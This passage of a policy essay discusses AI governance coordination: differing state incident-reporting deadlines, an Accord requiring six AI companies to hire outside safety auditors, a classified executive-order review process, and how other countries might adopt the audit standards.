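Governments at the Dialogue could agree on common definitions before they agree on common rules, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents. California and New York have coordinated the definitions in their laws, but California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York will give them 72 hours.

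The companies that signed the Accord have to hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). That gives them 93 days from signing to hire the auditors, while the Dialogue's first and second sessions are 300 days apart.

Speed does not guarantee good audits. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair. If the six companies' auditors use different methods, nobody will be able to compare their conclusions.

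These measures could pre-empt a UN rule. A company that already pays for an American audit will not want a different one for the UN. If Congress passes a federal law, American negotiators are unlikely to accept anything stricter. Obernolte and Trahan (2026) have already drafted a bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on frontier AI. The White House is also considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

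Other countries might copy the American rules, which would bring some of the consistency that Guterres wants. But most of them would have had no say in writing those rules, and Pakistan's delegate objected to exactly that in Geneva.

They also cannot copy the process for deciding which models the June executive order covers, because it is classified. In a September letter released by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier systems. The order may not be a useful template for testing anyway, because it does not mention tests and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role.

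The Accord's audits are a more promising place to start. The deadline for the control standards falls about three months before the New York session, so delegations could ask the six companies to publish the standards and explain how their auditors check them. A regulator in Brazil or Kenya could then decide which parts to adopt without waiting for a treaty.
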